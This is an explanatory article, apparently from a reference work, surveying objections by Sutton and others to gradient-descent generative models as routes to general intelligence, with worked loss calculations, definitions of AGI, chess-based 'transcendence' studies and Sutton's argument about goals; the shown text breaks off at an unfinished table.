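# Objections to gradient-descent generative models as routes to general intelligence

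## Generative training, gradient descent and the meaning of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. The systems now closest to that description, among them ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, begin as generative models. A generative model is a network that engineers adjust until its output resembles a large collection of examples, usually text, images or video that people made. They adjust it by gradient descent, which changes the network in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces its error. Companies then train the network further and connect it to other software.

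Several well-known researchers doubt that training generative models by gradient descent will lead to general intelligence, including Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzle tests, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Critics commonly raise four objections. The first is that a model trained to imitate human writing learns how people describe the world, but not how the world responds to actions. The second is that such a model has no goal, so nothing it does can count as right or wrong for it. The third is that gradient descent settles on any solution that fits the training examples, and many such solutions fail on unfamiliar problems. The fourth is that learning stops when training stops, so the system cannot build up knowledge from its own work.

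### How a network learns to predict text

A language model, as defined in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), takes in text and returns a probability for every word that might come next. Strictly, the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which Meta set by training the model on more than 15 trillion tokens.

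Training starts with a passage from the collection. At each position the network assigns its probabilities, and the program looks up the word that really came next. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −ln p(true next word)

The loss is zero if the network gave the true word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. One step of gradient descent then changes the weights:

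θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and θ′ for their new values. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the minus sign makes the step go toward lower loss.

Suppose only three words could follow "The kettle is on the", and the network gives *stove* a probability of 0.50, *table* 0.30 and *moon* 0.20. The passage continues with *table*, so the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. (With *stove* it would have been 0.69, with *moon* 1.61.) Inside the network each word has a score, and the probabilities come from raising the number e to each score and dividing by the total. The slope of the loss for each score works out as the word's probability, minus 1 if the word is the true one. A single step with η = 1, applied directly to the scores, does this:

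| Possible next word | Probability before | Change to its score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.500 | −0.50 | 0.283 |
| table (the true word) | 0.300 | +0.70 | 0.564 |
| moon | 0.200 | −0.20 | 0.153 |

The loss falls from 1.20 to 0.57. Real training takes much smaller steps, averages the loss over many positions, and changes the weights that produced the scores. It finds the slope for each weight by working backwards through the network.

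*Table* will not always be the right answer. If the collection contains many passages like this one, and 60% continue with *stove*, 30% with *table* and 10% with *moon*, then a network that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.90. A network that gives 0.90 to *stove*, the most common word, and 0.05 to each of the others does worse, at 1.26. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) sets out the well-known general result that the expected loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies in the text. The loss is therefore lowest when the gap is zero. Every training step pushes the network towards that point, though no real network reaches it.

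This is what "imitation" means technically. If most people writing in a certain setting get a fact wrong, the model with the lowest loss gets it wrong equally often in that setting. Minimizing loss also rewards knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The square root of 4 is" and another that breaks off before naming who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Predicting the next words well takes some arithmetic and some literary history, and a network trained on enough text learns to supply both.

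At every position during this phase, the network receives the true preceding text instead of its own guesses, so its outputs don't affect what it receives next. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice teacher forcing. The text comes mostly from the web. Companies rarely publish the composition of their collections, but *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes an open one, Dolma, whose three trillion tokens are 85.3% web pages. Collection also has to stop at some date, which was the end of September 2024 for GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025.

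### What companies add after pretraining

Engineers call this first phase pretraining and its product a base model. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT. A user asked the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it returned another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This output is plausible as the continuation of a document but useless as an answer.

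All later training is called post-training, and it usually begins with instruction tuning. Engineers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses and run the same next-token training on them, computing the loss only on the responses. The model is still imitating, but it now imitates demonstrations that somebody chose. Preference alignment comes next in the standard account. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The chosen answer only has to be the better of the two, so it can still be false, as is the preferred reply to a question about ketchup and smoothies in one well-known set of comparisons.

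Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a different kind of signal. The model writes its own attempts at a problem in mathematics or programming, a program called a verifier checks them, and gradient steps make the successful attempts more likely. The verifier may compare a final number with the known answer, run software tests or check a formal proof line by line. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, notes that teams working on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning and go straight from an instruction-tuned model to verifiable rewards.

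Mathematically, this is a smaller departure from pretraining than it looks. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites the cross-entropy gradient as the gradient of a reward. Suppose the model samples the next word from its own probabilities. A correct word receives a reward of 1 divided by the probability the model had given it, and a wrong word receives nothing. In the kettle example, the reward for *table* would be about 3.3. On this reading, pretraining is already reinforcement learning, with episodes one word long and a reward only for matching a human text. The later phase replaces the human text with the model's own attempts, often thousands of words long, and rewards passing a test of correctness instead of matching.

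That second change matters for the critics' case because a test of correctness can reward an answer that no person ever wrote. But if none of a model's attempts at a problem passes the test, there is no success to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* describes this limit by calling reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". That phrase may understate what reinforcement learning can do. Training can make a rare behaviour common and then build on it, so after enough rounds the model may behave very differently from how it did at the start.

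Companies also extend models in ways that involve no training. Jurafsky and Martin use "agent" to mean a language model that can call other programs, such as a search engine, a calculator or a database, by generating tokens that trigger an action. In ReAct, a popular design, the model writes a line of reasoning, issues an action and receives the result as further text, repeating these steps until it has an answer. A verifier can be used here too, to discard outputs that fail a check before they reach the user, which makes the combined system more reliable than the model alone.

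The weights stay fixed during all of this. A model can learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning, but only the input and the network activity it causes change. Jurafsky and Martin write that "whatever was learned has vanished" when the conversation ends.

### Three meanings of general intelligence

Whether any of the four objections succeeds depends a good deal on what general intelligence is, and the critics do not share a definition. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton adopted the definition of John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". On this view, something without goals is "just a behaving system". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter similarly define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve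 goals across a wide range of environments. According to *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025), their definition distils some seventy earlier ones.

If we accept McCarthy's definition of intelligence, as Sutton does, the objection that generative models lack goals is close to decisive against a base model. Predicting text does not change anything, and no amount of knowledge makes up for that. The objection is weaker against a model trained by reinforcement learning to find proofs, because finding a proof counts as success. Its force then depends largely on whether a goal that engineers fixed during training satisfies McCarthy's definition, or whether an intelligent system must form and revise its goals while it acts.

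Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by goals in this sense. The measure covers a stated scope of tasks and adjusts for the system's built-in knowledge, how much experience it received and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Skill is only the output of intelligence. Two students may get the same examination mark, one after a week's study and the other after memorising ten thousand past papers, but Chollet's measure would distinguish them. Similarly, when a network has processed 15 trillion tokens, its success on familiar kinds of problem is weak evidence of intelligence, because practice on that scale could have produced it. One might reply that pretraining is the counterpart of human evolution and schooling together. That would reclassify pretraining from experience to built-in knowledge, but the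 definition adjusts for both.

So on Chollet's definition, brittleness is direct evidence of low intelligence, though on other definitions it might be a temporary defect. The newest ARC test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), accordingly counts how many moves a system needs in an unfamiliar environment and compares that number with people's. However, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) warns that, without a principled account of what learning involves, broad enough pretraining could simulate learning and satisfy definitions of this kind.

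The remaining definition is about breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychometric theory of human abilities to split the total into ten parts worth 10% each, including general knowledge, mathematical ability, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Those totals are now of historical interest, since much stronger models have followed, but both models' score of zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning new information and keep it, bears directly on the argument. A system that stayed at zero there and had full marks everywhere else would score 90%. On this definition, the objection that learning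 stops with training is therefore enough by itself to show that a system falls short of general intelligence.

A framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also defines AGI by breadth and level of performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports the framework's principle that capabilities matter and the processes behind them do not. A critic who accepts that principle cannot object to imitation as such, and has to show that imitation limits what a system can do.

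A system can qualify as generally intelligent under one of these definitions but not another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current generative systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the family based on task performance, and not under those based on human psychometrics or skill-acquisition efficiency. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence has aged, but the definitions still measure different quantities, so a high score on one need not imply a high score on another.

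Part of the disagreement is about what intelligence is, rather than which quantity to measure. Dhar and colleagues distinguish the view that intelligence is breadth of performance from the view that it is a hidden property that explains the performance. They favour the first. A critic who holds the second can accept every test result in the literature and still deny that the system is intelligent, which makes the denial hard to refute and hard to base predictions on.

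Some popular definitions of general intelligence are too loose or too demanding to settle whether generative models can reach it. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, points out that "human-level" has no fixed comparator, since people differ widely and so do the tasks they are good at. "Able to solve any problem" is too demanding, because no algorithm can determine for every computer program whether it will ever stop. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Legg and Hutter's definition, which covers all computable environments. Majumdar concludes that generality is meaningful only relative to a stated set of tasks, a weighting of those tasks and a budget of resources. Critics and enthusiasts both need to specify these. An argument that would disqualify every possible machine, and people too, is not an objection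 to generative models in particular.

### Which part of the method an objection hits

"Generative models trained by gradient descent" combine at least four things: the optimiser (gradient descent), the objective (resemble the examples), the data (human-made) and the practice of freezing the weights when training ends. A system can have some of these without the others. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by gradient descent from games against itself, without a single human game, so objections to gradient descent apply to it but objections to human data do not. The agent that Sutton described to Patel would contain a model that predicts the results of the agent's actions. It would learn to predict much as a language model does, but from the agent's own experience instead of human-made examples.

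Freezing is the easiest of the four to separate from gradient descent, since the update formula allows further steps while a system is in use. The obstacles are cost and catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of training on new material to damage what the network has already learned.

Post-training changes some of these components and leaves others as they were:

| Phase | Where the text comes from | What the training rewards | Do the weights change? |
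|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Human writing, mostly from the web | Matching the next token | Yes, by gradient descent |
| Instruction tuning | Selected demonstrations | Matching the demonstrated response | Yes, by gradient descent |
| Preference alignment | Pairs of candidate answers | Being the preferred answer | Yes, by gradient descent |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The model's own attempts | Passing a check | Yes, by gradient descent |
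| Use with tools | Prompts, tool results, the model's own output | Nothing | No |

Objections to gradient descent and to frozen weights apply in full to current commercial systems. Objections to the generative objective and to human data concern pretraining, so they apply to the finished system only to the extent that pretraining has effects that later training cannot remove. How large those effects are is an empirical question, and the critics and their opponents give very different answers.

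### How strong the word "cannot" is

The mildest objection is that pretraining alone cannot produce general intelligence. Few people at the leading companies would dispute this, given how much they spend on the later phases of training. Refuting it would require a base model that was generally intelligent without further training.

A much bolder claim is that no system built on a pretrained generative model can reach general intelligence, whatever engineers add. Patel comes close to this when he summarizes Sutton's position as being that language models cannot learn on the job, so we will need a new architecture however much we scale them, and that this architecture will make the present approach obsolete. A single success would refute the claim, provided people could agree on what "built on" covers. If a future system learns continually but starts from the weights of a language model, it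 is unclear which side would be right. Patel pressed Sutton on this possibility.

Sutton's reply was more modest than the summary. He allowed that one can start with human knowledge and then apply methods that scale, and that this is not a mistake in principle. But he said that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad", because researchers become attached to the human knowledge and are overtaken by methods that learn from experience. This is a claim about which route is better, so it would not be refuted even if a language model with enough additions became generally intelligent. Sutton could still say that learning from experience would have got there sooner or gone further, and only a serious attempt at that route could test this. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports him as putting language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. That estimate is consistent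 with preferring a different starting point, but hard to reconcile with the phrase "dead end" in the headline of the Patel interview.

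## The argument from imitation

Sutton makes two related objections to imitation. In the September 2025 interview, he told Patel that language models copy people who understand the world, which is different from understanding it. In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a talk posted online on 31 May 2026, he added that copying cannot lead to discovery. The first four steps below come from the interview. The rest come from *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, The Decoder's news report on the talk.

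1. A language model learns from examples of what people wrote in particular situations.
2. It therefore learns to predict what a person would say.
3. Understanding the world means being able to predict what will happen, including what will follow from one's own actions.
4. The people who wrote the text had that ability, but a system can copy their words without acquiring it.
5. When the output of such a system is good, the credit usually belongs to the examples. When the output is truly new, it has gone beyond the examples, and nothing in the system makes the new part good.
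6. Discovery requires variation (producing different candidates), evaluation (testing them) and selective retention (keeping those that work).
7. An ordinary generative model produces variants but does not test them, so it cannot make discoveries.

Sutton illustrated the fifth step with an old joke about research that is both novel and good, except that "the parts that are good are not novel" and the novel parts are not good. He accepts that people often don't want novelty. A summary should not contain new facts, and a copy can be very useful if it is faster or cheaper than the original. He is concerned with science, where the aim is to find out something nobody knew.

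The objection applies only to models that do not evaluate their own output as they run, so Sutton exempts several well-known systems. He considers AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaFold (which predicts protein structures), AlphaProof (which finds mathematical proofs), GT Sophy (which drives simulated racing cars) and the programming agent Claude Code "capable of true creativity and true discovery". In his view they all have a means of evaluation that ordinary generative AI lacks. For example, a proof checker accepts or rejects each step, and a program passes or fails its tests. A person can also supply the evaluation by picking the best of several generated images.

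The most important case here is Claude Code, a language model pretrained on human text that writes code, runs it and reads the results. If it can make discoveries, learning by imitation does not disqualify a system from making them, and the dispute is then about how much of science a machine can check. The Decoder calls it an open question how far the approach extends beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks. AlphaFold fits the list less well. Its engineers trained it largely on protein structures measured in laboratories, and when it runs it has only an estimate of its own confidence, not an independent test. But it predicts a fact about the world rather than what somebody would say, so it satisfies the third step better than the sixth.

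Sutton had already made a similar exception for mathematics in the interview. When Patel mentioned that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of computation, whereas a system has to learn from experience what happens in the physical world.

Patel also objected that people imitate. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders, perhaps with small adjustments. Sutton agreed with this account but called imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning, which people share with other animals. The example helps Patel more than Sutton allowed in one respect, because generations of hunters did the varying, testing and retaining, and a newcomer who copies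 them gets the results without repeating the tests. Human writing contains a great deal of this kind of knowledge, but copying alone is not discovery in Sutton's sense because it adds nothing new.

### What the training objective rewards

*What Broke & Why* puts the objection more bluntly, in a passage on teaching a model when to search for more information: "Imitate them perfectly and you match them. You do not pass them." On this view the people who supply the examples set a ceiling. Whether they do depends on what perfect imitation would be, which the training objective defines exactly. The expected loss H(p, q) is a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model:

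H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here p stands for the true frequencies in the data and q for the model's probabilities. The constant, H(p), is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows all the frequencies. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies next-token training to particle physics, calls it the irreducible loss, since no model can have a lower average loss.

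In the kettle example, the entropy is 0.90 and the overconfident network's average loss is 1.26, so its divergence is 0.36. It incurs that penalty even though *stove* is the best single guess. The same equation holds for whole documents, because a document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model at the optimum would write each possible document exactly as often as people do, including documents with mistakes.

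Real models fall short of this. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) attributes part of the shortfall to imperfect training and the rest to the limits of what a given kind of network can represent. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) examined OLMo 2, a family of open language models, and concluded that pretrained models tend to spread some probability over continuations that are not in the data, rather than being overconfident about common ones. The formula helps explain this, because moving 5% of the probability to words that nobody writes raises the loss by only about 0.05, while giving almost no probability to a word that people do write can raise it a great deal. A base model that samples from its own probabilities will therefore make mistakes of its own as well as the ones people make.

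Reaching the optimum also doesn't constrain how the model responds to inputs that are missing from the data. The expected loss weights each input by how often it occurs, so the model can respond to these inputs in any way without changing the loss. Very rare inputs are constrained only slightly. If a prompt turns up once in a billion inputs, a divergence of 10 on that prompt adds only 0.00000001 to the average.

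In *Position* (2024), Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues demonstrated this with a language of *a*s and *b*s that has two rules: each string must contain equal numbers of the two letters, and no *a* may follow a *b*. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on such strings, then gave it openings that break the second rule, such as *abaa*. In 43.7% of cases, it completed them with equal numbers of each letter. They also trained two other models with extra examples, which were helpful for one and harmful for the other. All three models reached the same minimal loss on test strings from the language, but they differed widely in how often they kept the numbers equal on the unfamiliar openings. For a more realistic setting, they proved that a model can match its training data as closely as one likes and still lack in-context learning.

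The ceiling argument is weaker where there is nobody to imitate, as is usually the case with an unsolved research problem, because perfect imitation then has no meaning. But the training objective also gives no reason to expect the network to do well on such a problem. Its output depends on its design and on which of the many solutions that fit the training data equally well gradient descent happens to reach.

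### Predicting text and writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI best known for his warnings about superintelligence, challenged the ceiling argument from another direction in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He pointed out that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Someone writing an entry can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model predicting the page is given 8,633 first and has to find the factors. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this is far beyond any language model when the primes are large enough, but the task still requires more ability than writing the entry did.

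A scientific paper describes an experiment and then gives the results. Whoever wrote the results section only had to report what had happened in the laboratory, but a model has to predict how the experiment came out to predict that section well. In such cases, what a person would say and what will happen are nearly the same, so Sutton's contrast between them doesn't hold.

Part of the argument from imitation still holds. Sutton wants a system to learn what follows from its own actions in its own circumstances. Text records what followed from other people's actions, usually in situations that somebody thought worth describing. For example, a model could learn from thousands of papers that heating a mixture too quickly ruins it, but have no way to learn from a mixture it has just ruined.

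Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) offers a different defence. It argues that people are also predictors, though they predict their next sensation instead of the next token. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses language models just because they are predictors. It has less force against Sutton, because his own proposed agent predicts all the time and his objection is to what a language model predicts.

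Yudkowsky also argued that a system trained on human mistakes need not be prone to them. He compared the model to an actress who knows a character well enough to guess the character's mistakes and act them out. Chess offers a way to test this. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves and takes the player's rating as an input. They collected over a million positions in which the network predicts a serious mistake for the weakest players and the best move for stronger ones. They then used simple classifiers to read 172 relevant facts about the board, such as whether a piece was under threat, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating given to the network.

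In a second test they retrained only the last layer of the network, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. For ratings below 1200, the share of positions where it chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, measured on positions not used in the retraining. The network had represented much of what it needed for strong play even when it was predicting weak play. This supports the comparison with an actress, but it doesn't show that a predictor can surpass everyone it learned from. Maia-2 had also trained on games by much stronger players, so its knowledge could have come from them, and the new last layer learned from examples labelled with the best move.

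Yudkowsky also said that predicting text is harder than being a human. In the comments on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, one critic called this a type error, arguing that the brain also predicts its sensory input and that predicting every signal that reaches the retina has no upper limit of difficulty either. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant to rebut only the claim that training on human text can't make a system smarter than the text. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) also defends this more modest position, which seems right because the objective keeps rewarding better predictions after a model has passed human ability.

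Another commenter made the more damaging point that rewarding perfect prediction doesn't mean any feasible network will come close to it. Most tokens in a scientific paper depend on grammar, terminology and the habits of the field, and a network can reduce its loss for a long time by learning these before it gains much from predicting the experiment's results. We have to measure how close training brings a model to perfect prediction.

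### How a model can outplay the players it copied

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which a model trained purely by imitation can outperform everyone it imitated. In the paper's mathematical setting, a group of experts contribute equally to the training data, and every possible choice has a score. The researchers say that a model transcends its experts if its average score is higher than the best expert's.

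Their first result supports the ceiling argument. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the model's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities. If the model samples its choices directly from those probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's score.

But whoever runs the model can change how it samples, usually by adjusting a setting called temperature. The program typically raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 make likely choices more likely, and as T approaches zero, the model comes closer to always picking the most likely choice.

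Suppose every player in a group finds the best move in a certain position 40% of the time and makes each of three different errors 20% of the time. A model trained on their games and run at T = 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At T = 0.5 each probability is squared before rescaling, which gives 0.16 for the best move and 0.04 for each error, so the model plays the best move 0.16/0.28, or 57%, of the time. If it always takes the commonest move, it is right every time. Now suppose that another group also finds the best move 40% of the time, but 50% of its choices are one tempting error and 10% are some other error. The outcome is reversed:

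| Temperature | Best move found, scattered errors (20%, 20%, 20%) | Best move found, shared error (50%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 29% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The two groups are equally good at finding the move. Sampling at low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the players, so it removes errors that differ from player to player but repeats errors that most of them share.

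Zhang and colleagues proved that a model outperforms the best expert it imitates at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always taking the likeliest choice. They also proved that this happens in two simple cases. In the first, the model imitates a group of specialists who are each perfect in their own area and choose at random elsewhere, and the test covers more than one area. In the second, it imitates a single expert who is right except for occasional random slips. A model run at low temperature no longer matches the data, so the ceiling holds for imitation as the training objective defines it, but not for the way people use the trained model.

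To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, each with 50 million weights, on games from the chess site Lichess, where the average player has a rating of about 1500. The networks received only the written record of the games, without the rules, the board or the players' ratings. ChessFormer 1000 learned from games by players rated no higher than 1000, and the other two networks had caps of 1300 and 1500. Each network played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

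| Highest rating in the training games | Rating reached at a temperature of 0.001 | Did it surpass its players? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450–1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | About 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | About 1500 | No |

At the ordinary temperature of 1, none of the models played clearly better than the players they learned from, as the theory predicts. When the researchers lowered the temperature, ChessFormer 1000 matched Stockfish's first choice on 29.6% of moves, up from 22.6%. Its average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per position, but the gain was much larger in a few positions, which suggests that most of the improvement came from avoiding occasional blunders. A related blog post, *Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024), mentions that the work was inspired by the first Maia network, which learned from players rated between 1100 and 1200 and reached a rating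 of about 1500.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. A 1000-rated player may be roughly a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, so a vote among many such players recovers the stronger play. But a 1500-rated player does not seem to be a 2000-rated player with random mistakes, because errors at that level are more often shared, perhaps because the players fail to understand the same kinds of position. In support of this, the researchers found that moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. They could measure this only for positions that occurred more than 100 times, mostly openings and endgames, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

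*CHSM8* (2026) later reports a chess model, also trained only by supervised prediction, that beat the 1500-capped ChessFormer by a margin equivalent to about 363 rating points. This makes it less likely that all three models ended up near 1500 because of a general limit on how well small networks trained on written games can play. The *CHSM8* model and ChessFormer differed in both training data and design, so the comparison doesn't identify what held ChessFormer back.

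The chess result convincingly refutes the ceiling argument, but it is a much weaker reply to Sutton's talk. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Every good move that the vote selects is one that many of the players would have made. However, a game consists of many moves, and none of these players may have been able to play a whole game without blunders. Similarly, a long proof could be new even if every step were familiar. The line between the good and the novel is therefore less sharp than Sutton's joke implies, although somebody or something still has to recognise that the proof is worth keeping.

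### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory beyond majority voting. Its experiments used artificial experts who wrote about an invented world, so that a pretrained model could not already know the answers. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right but made independent errors, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly.

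Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but Abreu and colleagues found that the correct answer can still dominate the text if people write more about subjects they understand than about those they don't. If a lawyer and a doctor each know only their own field and write only about that, a model of their combined writing can answer both legal and medical questions, at any temperature, while each of them can answer only one kind. The proof that plain sampling never beats the best expert doesn't apply here, because it assumes that all the experts contribute equally to every subject. In the experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept closely to what they knew.

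People can also choose the examples a model learns from. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) cites a model with 1.7 billion weights that learned from high-quality data and outperformed its teacher, which had 235 billion. A student that trains on its teacher's better attempts can outperform the teacher's average. But someone has to evaluate the attempts and keep the good ones, which Sutton says discovery requires, and the student only copies the result.

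The hardest case for imitation is a question that no single expert can answer. One expert might know who Ada's mother is, and another where that woman was born, but neither could say where Ada's mother was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a language model on 80,000 combined facts of this type, each within one expert's knowledge, and tested it on combinations that crossed from one expert to another. It answered 34% correctly, against 20% for a simple guessing rule, although it had learned nearly all the separate facts. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

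Those correct answers appeared in none of the sources, so they are small counterexamples to the claim that generative output is never both good and novel. But the model was wrong more often than right unless it wrote out the step, and the researchers, who had the answer key, evaluated its output. The taxonomy also leaves out what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, which is closer to Sutton's subject.

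Next-token training may even work against combining facts. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used a stricter test, in which the intermediate step was always a person or place that had never filled that role in any combined training example. An ordinary small transformer answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly. Zhang and Chen then designed a network that explicitly passes the intermediate answer to a second round of processing. When they trained it to predict only the final answer, it reached about 99% accuracy and stayed close to that. When they trained it to predict every word, as language models do, its accuracy rose to an average peak of 78% and then fell, ending between 14% and 86% in different runs. The network could still recall both facts while its ability to combine them declined.

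Both conditions used the same gradient descent, so the result suggests that the generative objective was the cause. The evidence is mixed, because accuracy also declined under answer-only training when the networks used another common way of representing word order. The networks were also tiny and learned an artificial language, and the experiment does not show whether large models lose the ability in the same way.

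Imitation has a further problem when the model copies someone with abilities it lacks. People may spend days on a paragraph, while a language model has to predict each word with a fixed amount of computation. Yudkowsky gives this as one reason why predicting text is harder than writing it. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) shows how this mismatch can also make the demonstrator a poor guide. The strongest chess networks that play without searching ahead learn by copying a program that does search. The best move for a player who can calculate what follows may not be the best for one who can't, and the network soon reaches positions that the program would have avoided.

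Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained such a network further by rewarding it for its results in games against itself. Its accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network had failed, the winning move was already its second choice, and the new training mostly promoted such moves. It recovered no solutions that the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

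## The argument from missing goals

Miłosz and colleagues could use reward to improve their chess network because a game has a result, whereas a conversation has one only if somebody defines it. Sutton thinks this undermines language models. He told Patel that trying to do without a goal or any sense of better or worse is "exactly starting in the wrong place".

### From goals to ground truth

The argument came up when Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior, a set of reasonable first guesses that later training from experience can improve. Sutton's reasons for rejecting this form a chain:

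1. An action is right or wrong only relative to a goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward.
2. A language model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say.
3. There is therefore no ground truth, meaning no fact against which to check what it said.
4. Without ground truth, the model gets no feedback in normal use, so it has nothing to learn from.
5. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about what the truth is. Where there is no truth, pretraining cannot supply prior knowledge.

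The third step doesn't follow from the second. Sutton described a kind of ground truth that needs no goal, in which a system predicts what will happen and then sees what happens. He therefore needs a separate premise to reach his conclusion, that language models do not predict what will happen. He asserted this, saying they have no prediction of how a person will respond to them. Patel objected that you can ask a model what the user might say next. Sutton granted that the model would answer, but said it would not be surprised if the user said something else, because it would not change as a result.

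The surprise in a user's reply is easy to compute. A network that processes the reply can assign a probability to each word, so a program could calculate the cross-entropy loss and take a gradient step. Commercial chat systems do not normally do this during a conversation, and instruction tuning, which counts only the loss on the model's own responses, may have made their predictions of users worse. The reply still provides a fact to check predictions against, but the system does not update on it. This part of the argument is therefore the objection that learning stops with training, and it would apply equally to a frozen system that had goals.

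The fifth step seems too strong, since it would rule out pretraining first and adding rewards later. Someone who reads about a city before visiting can't test what they have read until they arrive, but it still gives them prior knowledge. Similarly, once engineers add a verifier, a base model's probabilities become first guesses about what will succeed. Without those guesses, there would be few successes to reinforce. The step holds at most for a base model that nobody ever tests.

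### Why Sutton says next-token prediction is not a goal

Patel also proposed that language models have the goal of predicting the next token. Sutton answered that this is not a goal, because predicting the tokens that arrive does not affect them or anything else. In his view, a system that only predicts, however accurately, has no substantive goal.

His claim is literally true of pretraining. Because of teacher forcing, the network receives the same text whatever it guessed. When people use the model, its output does affect what comes next, since the program adds each token to the input and a person or another program may respond. But by then there is no true next token to compare with the output. A base model therefore never has both influence and a checkable answer at the same time. Pursuing a goal requires both, because the system has to be able to bring about a result that counts as success.

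People often reply to Sutton that prediction has a right answer. That is a good reply to the claim that there is no ground truth, at least during training. But it doesn't show that predicting is a goal, because a seismograph's readings can also be right or wrong even though a seismograph has no goals.

### Four senses of having a goal

Much of the disagreement comes from using "goal" for four different things:

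| What "goal" refers to | Example | Does a base model have it? | Does a trained agent have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
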